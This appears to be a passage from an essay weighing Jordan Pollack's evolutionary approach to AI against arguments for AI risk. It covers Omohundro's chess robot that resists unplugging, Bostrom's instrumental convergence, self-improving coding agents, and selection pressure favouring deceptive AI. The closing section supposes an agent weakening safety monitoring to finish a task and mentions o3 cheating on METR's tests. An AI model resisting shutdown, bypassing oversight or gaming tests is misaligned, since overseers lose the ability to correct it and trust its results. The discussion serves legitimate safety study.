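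*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out almost every historical comparison, because the mechanisms always differ in some way. This is a good reply to his broadest claim, that AI forecasts should not refer to evolution at all, but a weaker one to his specific point about separate training runs. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls his account of evolutionary history misleading. The account is at least too simple, because young songbirds and chimpanzees also learn from their elders, so some of what an animal learns survives its death.

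The coin experiment answers Pope better than either reply because it fits his own description of a relevant example. Langosco and colleagues trained one network, stopped, and then gave it new levels. The argument from behaviour therefore holds without evidence from evolution, but it no longer gives a reason to think the mismatch will be severe. Human history seemed to show that an enormous amount of selection can leave almost no trace of the original target, whereas moving the coin in a small share of training levels went a long way towards fixing the CoinRun program.

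*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* suggests that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder can notice a bad temper and stop breeding from that line, much as an AI company can change its training after seeing how a model behaves. Most dogs are friendly, which is encouraging, but pugs often have trouble breathing, which breeders didn't intend. Breeding is less blind than the process Pollack admires, because a person with some foresight keeps deciding what to select. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* prefers to compare training with how people acquire values during their lives, and finds that comparison less worrying, but considers experiments on language models more useful than any analogy.

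### Checking a design that nobody understands

Yudkowsky objected to evolved AI long before language models. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) lists directed evolution among the ways to build an AI that wipes out humanity, because evolution does not hold the system to a fixed target. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), he accepted that evolution would eventually produce an AI, though perhaps only with a computer the size of the Moon. But he argued that people who don't know how their AI works have no grounds for predicting that it will do anything good.

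That essay lists several ways of trying to build AI without understanding intelligence, including running the best available neural networks on a computer as powerful as a brain. Yudkowsky granted that evolution and copying a brain would work in the end, but he did not say the same of the neural network method, which is the closest on the list to what succeeded. Pollack's general advice was a better guide to building capable systems, but that does not mean he was right to be relaxed about what they might do.

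In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) explains why he thinks understanding matters. He points out that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, yet engineers make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. He fears that AI will instead come about much as humans did, through a gradual build-up of parts that worked, and that its makers will believe it friendly without knowing what made it so. He thinks this mistaken belief, more than the ignorance itself, leads to catastrophe. He warns that evolved programs mostly do what people ask under the conditions tested, but may also do something else.

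In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written during a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that testing cannot guarantee that an AI has acquired the right values. For example, all hundred controllers pass every test until someone moves the coin.

Pollack would probably answer that the understanding Yudkowsky wants is unavailable. If minds are too complex for people to design, as he argues, people may not be able to understand one well enough to vouch for it either. But this is a reason to go ahead only for someone who already thinks the result is worth the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that nobody knows what structures training produces, but they conclude that companies should stop trying to build superintelligence, which Pollack's premise supports at least as well as it supports his own conclusion.

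Researchers could still study a system after training, as biologists study animals that nobody designed. Pollack and Blair did something similar with their failed backgammon runs, but they could use Pubeval to tell which runs had failed. Researchers have no equivalent opponent for testing what an AI will do in situations its makers have not thought of.

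## Whether a superintelligence must be an agent with goals

Pollack's theory explains where capable designs come from, while the best-known arguments for AI catastrophe are about what a very capable design would do once it existed. In most of them, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, is a single agent with its own aims. Pollack does not appear to have discussed these arguments, so his theory's implications for them must be inferred.

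### The case for a single agent

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also considered it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

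Good's argument requires a machine to be skilled at design, whether or not it has goals, but that skill has to produce large enough improvements. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to a score of 100, and each later one adds half as much as the last. The score keeps rising but never reaches 120. Good also compares one machine with one person, whereas people build computers in large groups. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* similarly argues that inventions are collective achievements and that humanity is already collectively superintelligent. A machine that was better at design than any individual engineer might still be worse at it than the industry that made it, at least until someone ran thousands of copies.

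The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought goals into the argument. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being unplugged, because it can't play when it is off. It would try to get more hardware to help it play, and would have no particular reason to care whom it hurt in the process. It would also guard its goal against change, because a later version with the goal of playing another game would play less chess.

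He also had a reason to expect such goals to be consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets and end up where they started. Competitors in a market or in nature gain by exploiting such inconsistency, so competition tends to remove it. But competition acts only on weaknesses that rivals have already found, while a self-improving AI could look for all of its own weaknesses in advance.

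The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two claims about intelligence and goals in his paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the paper, he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of this skill could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant AI might care only about calculating the digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would still have reasons to seek many of the same things, including survival, resources and better technology. Together, the two theses suggest that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous without being hostile to people.

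Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that acts to achieve a goal, so his argument assumes an agent from the start. Bostrom is more careful. He says an agent has a reason to survive only if its final goal concerns the future, and he predicts unlimited expansion only for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He also doubts that an agent would always remove its inconsistencies, since they do it little harm if it never meets a clever bookmaker who could exploit them. An agent might even want less intelligence, much as the larva of the sea squirt digests part of its own brain once it has attached itself to a rock.

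Even a modest goal may be unsafe. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking its count and acquiring resources for more checks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted, and each check cuts the remaining chance to a tenth. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points of certainty, the next 0.09 and the one after that 0.009. If each check uses resources that the agent values as much as 0.05 points of certainty, it stops after two checks, but if checking uses nothing it values and it has no better use for its time, it never stops.

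### Many machines and many services

Pollack pictured capable machines quite differently. In 2001 he compared the future of robotics to the tool industry, which sells drills, lathes and saws but no general-purpose tool. He expected an industry making hundreds of kinds of "dumb, special-purpose machines". His laboratory's work on learning also spread ability across a population. In 2007 he described incentives the laboratory had developed that could lead a community of learners to teach each other.

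The closest proposal in AI safety comes from K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggests thinking of advanced AI as a set of services that systems perform for clients, such as translation or chip design. General intelligence would then be the ability to develop new services as people wanted them, and no single system would need to have it.

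Drexler accepts that an intelligence explosion could happen, but not that it would require an AI that rewrites itself. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as improving training methods and writing tests, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. If machines took over more and more of these tasks, progress could become extremely fast. This research could also produce self-improving agents, possibly dangerous ones.

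He also uses Bostrom's first thesis to limit the second. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then a very intelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence. That task ends once the sentence is translated, and a translator that stopped to acquire a power station would be wasting resources. Drexler expects training to remove such waste. As the paperclip calculation shows, this depends on someone making sure that extra effort counts against the system.

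Pollack and Drexler both reject the idea that intelligence has to take the form of a mind, but they disagree about evolution. Drexler is reassured by how much engineering differs from evolution. Organisms have to survive continuously and act for themselves in the world, and evolution selects for reproduction, whereas an AI system can run on demand and its makers keep it because it does a job. Pollack wanted to bring back open-ended evolution, so Drexler's reassurance applies least to Pollack's programme. Drexler himself says that evolutionary pressure turned simpler ancestors into powerful agents, and that problematic agents could also emerge unintentionally from AI services.

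Language models have since made specialization less necessary, because one model can translate, write code and plan a project. Drexler argued that general agents would offer no compelling value over services, but companies now sell such agents, probably because it costs money to have a person approve every step. His proposal still shows that a superintelligence doesn't have to be one agent with one lasting aim, though it doesn't rule out people building one.

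### A mindless process can produce a mind

A process without a mind can produce beings that have minds and make plans, as natural selection did with people. Pollack's argument depends on this, because he wants to copy the process to produce minds. His theory therefore gives no reason to think the products will lack goals. Omohundro anticipated the point in 2008, when he said he didn't care whether a goal-seeking system came from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms (a common kind of evolutionary algorithm).

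Pollack's laboratory had already evolved a backgammon program that was, in a thin sense, an agent with the goal of winning. It always chose the move it rated highest, although random changes and a scoring rule had produced it. It was harmless because it could only choose backgammon moves, none of which could get it more computing power.

Pollack forecast sentience, which is different from having goals. An animal might feel pain without planning anything, and a chess program pursues a win but presumably feels nothing. Open-ended evolution, however, makes programs compete for resources. If they shared a limited supply of computer time, those that secured more of it would tend to leave more copies, even if nobody had asked for such programs. So there is more reason to expect self-preserving agents from Pollack's route to AI than from training a translation program.

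Pollack's theory counts against the assumption that great ability requires an agent. Evolution designed eyes and wings without wanting anything, and it would not resist an attempt to stop it. A search program could design better bridges than any engineer and be just as passive. But if people used the same search to design agents, those agents might have goals and resist being stopped.

### Improvement by search

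Pollack argues that a mind is far too complex for programmers to write. By that argument, an AI with the design skills of a good software team could not rewrite itself, because its own mind would be far too complex for it as well. But Pollack's limit is on what human organizations can manage, and a machine with a better memory might manage more.

The argument also has little bearing on an AI that improves without understanding itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. *Hyperagents* (2026) calls this approach impractical in real-world settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaced proof with testing, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains. Pollack had recommended the same change for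 AI in general, from understanding a design to trying it out. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* also traces this kind of open-ended search to artificial life, Pollack's field.

The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent changes its own code, and the new version is then tested on programming problems. Working versions are kept in an archive, even if they aren't the best so far, and any of them can be the starting point for another version. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the result as a growing tree that lets the search follow several paths at once. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

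This was real self-improvement, since better versions of the agent went on to make further changes, but the language model inside stayed the same throughout. *Recursivism* (2026) notes that the environment and the overall objective also stayed fixed, so the search was less open-ended than nature's. *Hyperagents* adds that the loop depends on the fact that fixing software in a test uses much the same skills as editing one's own code. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at improving itself as a result.

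High scores can also mislead the search, because an agent that does only moderately well on a test may still produce excellent descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that addresses this mismatch between an agent's test performance and its capacity to improve. It guides the search using the performance of an agent's descendants as well as the agent's own.

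Companies improve AI more conventionally. Their engineers use language models to help write code, including code for training new models.

Research speeds up less than coding does. If AI did a quarter of all research work instantly and the remaining tasks took as long as before, one after another, research would go about 1.33 times as fast. If AI did 90%, research would go ten times as fast, so the speedup depends heavily on the tasks that are hardest to hand over.

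This way of working also exposes a gap in the complexity argument. An AI that helps to build its successor works on the training software, which teams of people already manage, and training produces the successor's mind. Pollack's limit applies to writing that mind directly, which the AI doesn't have to do. His own view that a simple process can produce something far more complex than its code explains why ordinary engineering can achieve so much.

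So far this looks more like Drexler's account than Good's, with AI working on many separate tasks while people direct and review the work. But a company may rely on one family of models for much of that work, which makes the arrangement less varied than the specialized services Drexler had in mind. If those models shared a fault, it could affect many tasks at once.

### Danger without a single agent

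Some arguments for AI risk don't assume a dominant machine with a plan. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made one in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, a way for traits to pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions. Companies and armed forces adopt whichever systems give them an advantage and model the next ones on them. If an AI that deceives people or gathers influence does better in this competition, those traits will spread even if nobody wanted them.

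Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild, because people with foresight choose which systems to keep and can choose docile ones. The objection is strong when buyers can see a harmful trait and suffer from it themselves, but weaker when the harm falls on others or the trait is an ability to appear docile. It would also offer little reassurance about a system built on Pollack's plan, because under open-ended evolution people would no longer choose which systems to keep.

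Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies and governments serve people partly because employers need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after the people who used to do them, and those people will have less power to object. This could happen even if no AI sought power and each one did exactly what its owner asked.

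*Evolutionary Transition* takes a more hopeful view of the same development. It places AI among the major transitions in the history of life, in which separate organisms came to depend on each other as parts of a larger whole. City dwellers already can't survive without machines. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will need the machines while the machines and their owners no longer need most people.

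The main objection is that people would notice they were losing power. They would still have votes and property, and if their AI systems really served them, they could ask those systems how to stop the decline. That might well work for a problem one government could solve alone. The objection is less convincing where every company would like its rivals to keep employing people but can't afford to be the only one that does. People could also lose some of their power before they agreed on what to do.

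Pollack's forecast about sales software contains the beginnings of both arguments. He predicted that the software would make money by exploiting customers' weaknesses and then replace the staff in car showrooms. The software is selected for the revenue it brings in, as in Hendrycks's account, and the sales staff lose the wages that gave them some influence, as in Kulveit and colleagues'. None of this requires the software to have goals. Pollack said in 2001 that special-purpose robots might put people out of work, as cash machines had done to bank tellers, but he treated this as ordinary disruption. He did not consider what would happen if nearly every occupation were affected at once.

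### Goals or over-persistence

An agent can get around a safeguard without having a lasting aim. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow computer system, and the agent weakens the safety monitoring to free up processing time. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that intelligent machines would treat the barriers people put in their way as problems to solve.

But the agent may only be over-persistent, continuing a task when it should have stopped. An agent that has no goal beyond its current task may still remove an obstacle to finishing it. METR's tests of o3 also leave open whether the model had a further goal, because its cheating raised its score on the task it was given.

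Over-persistence is a less reassuring explanation than it sounds. Drexler may be right to expect that systems with limited tasks would have no use for survival or resources beyond the task. But such a system could still have a reason to bypass a safeguard that prevents it from finishing. Instrumental convergence would then operate on a small scale, over perhaps an hour rather than a century.

Researchers could learn more by giving an agent the same access on tasks where weakening the monitoring would not help. An agent that was merely over-persistent should leave the monitoring alone. If it kept interfering with the monitoring across unrelated tasks, and after each task was finished, that would be much better evidence of a lasting aim.
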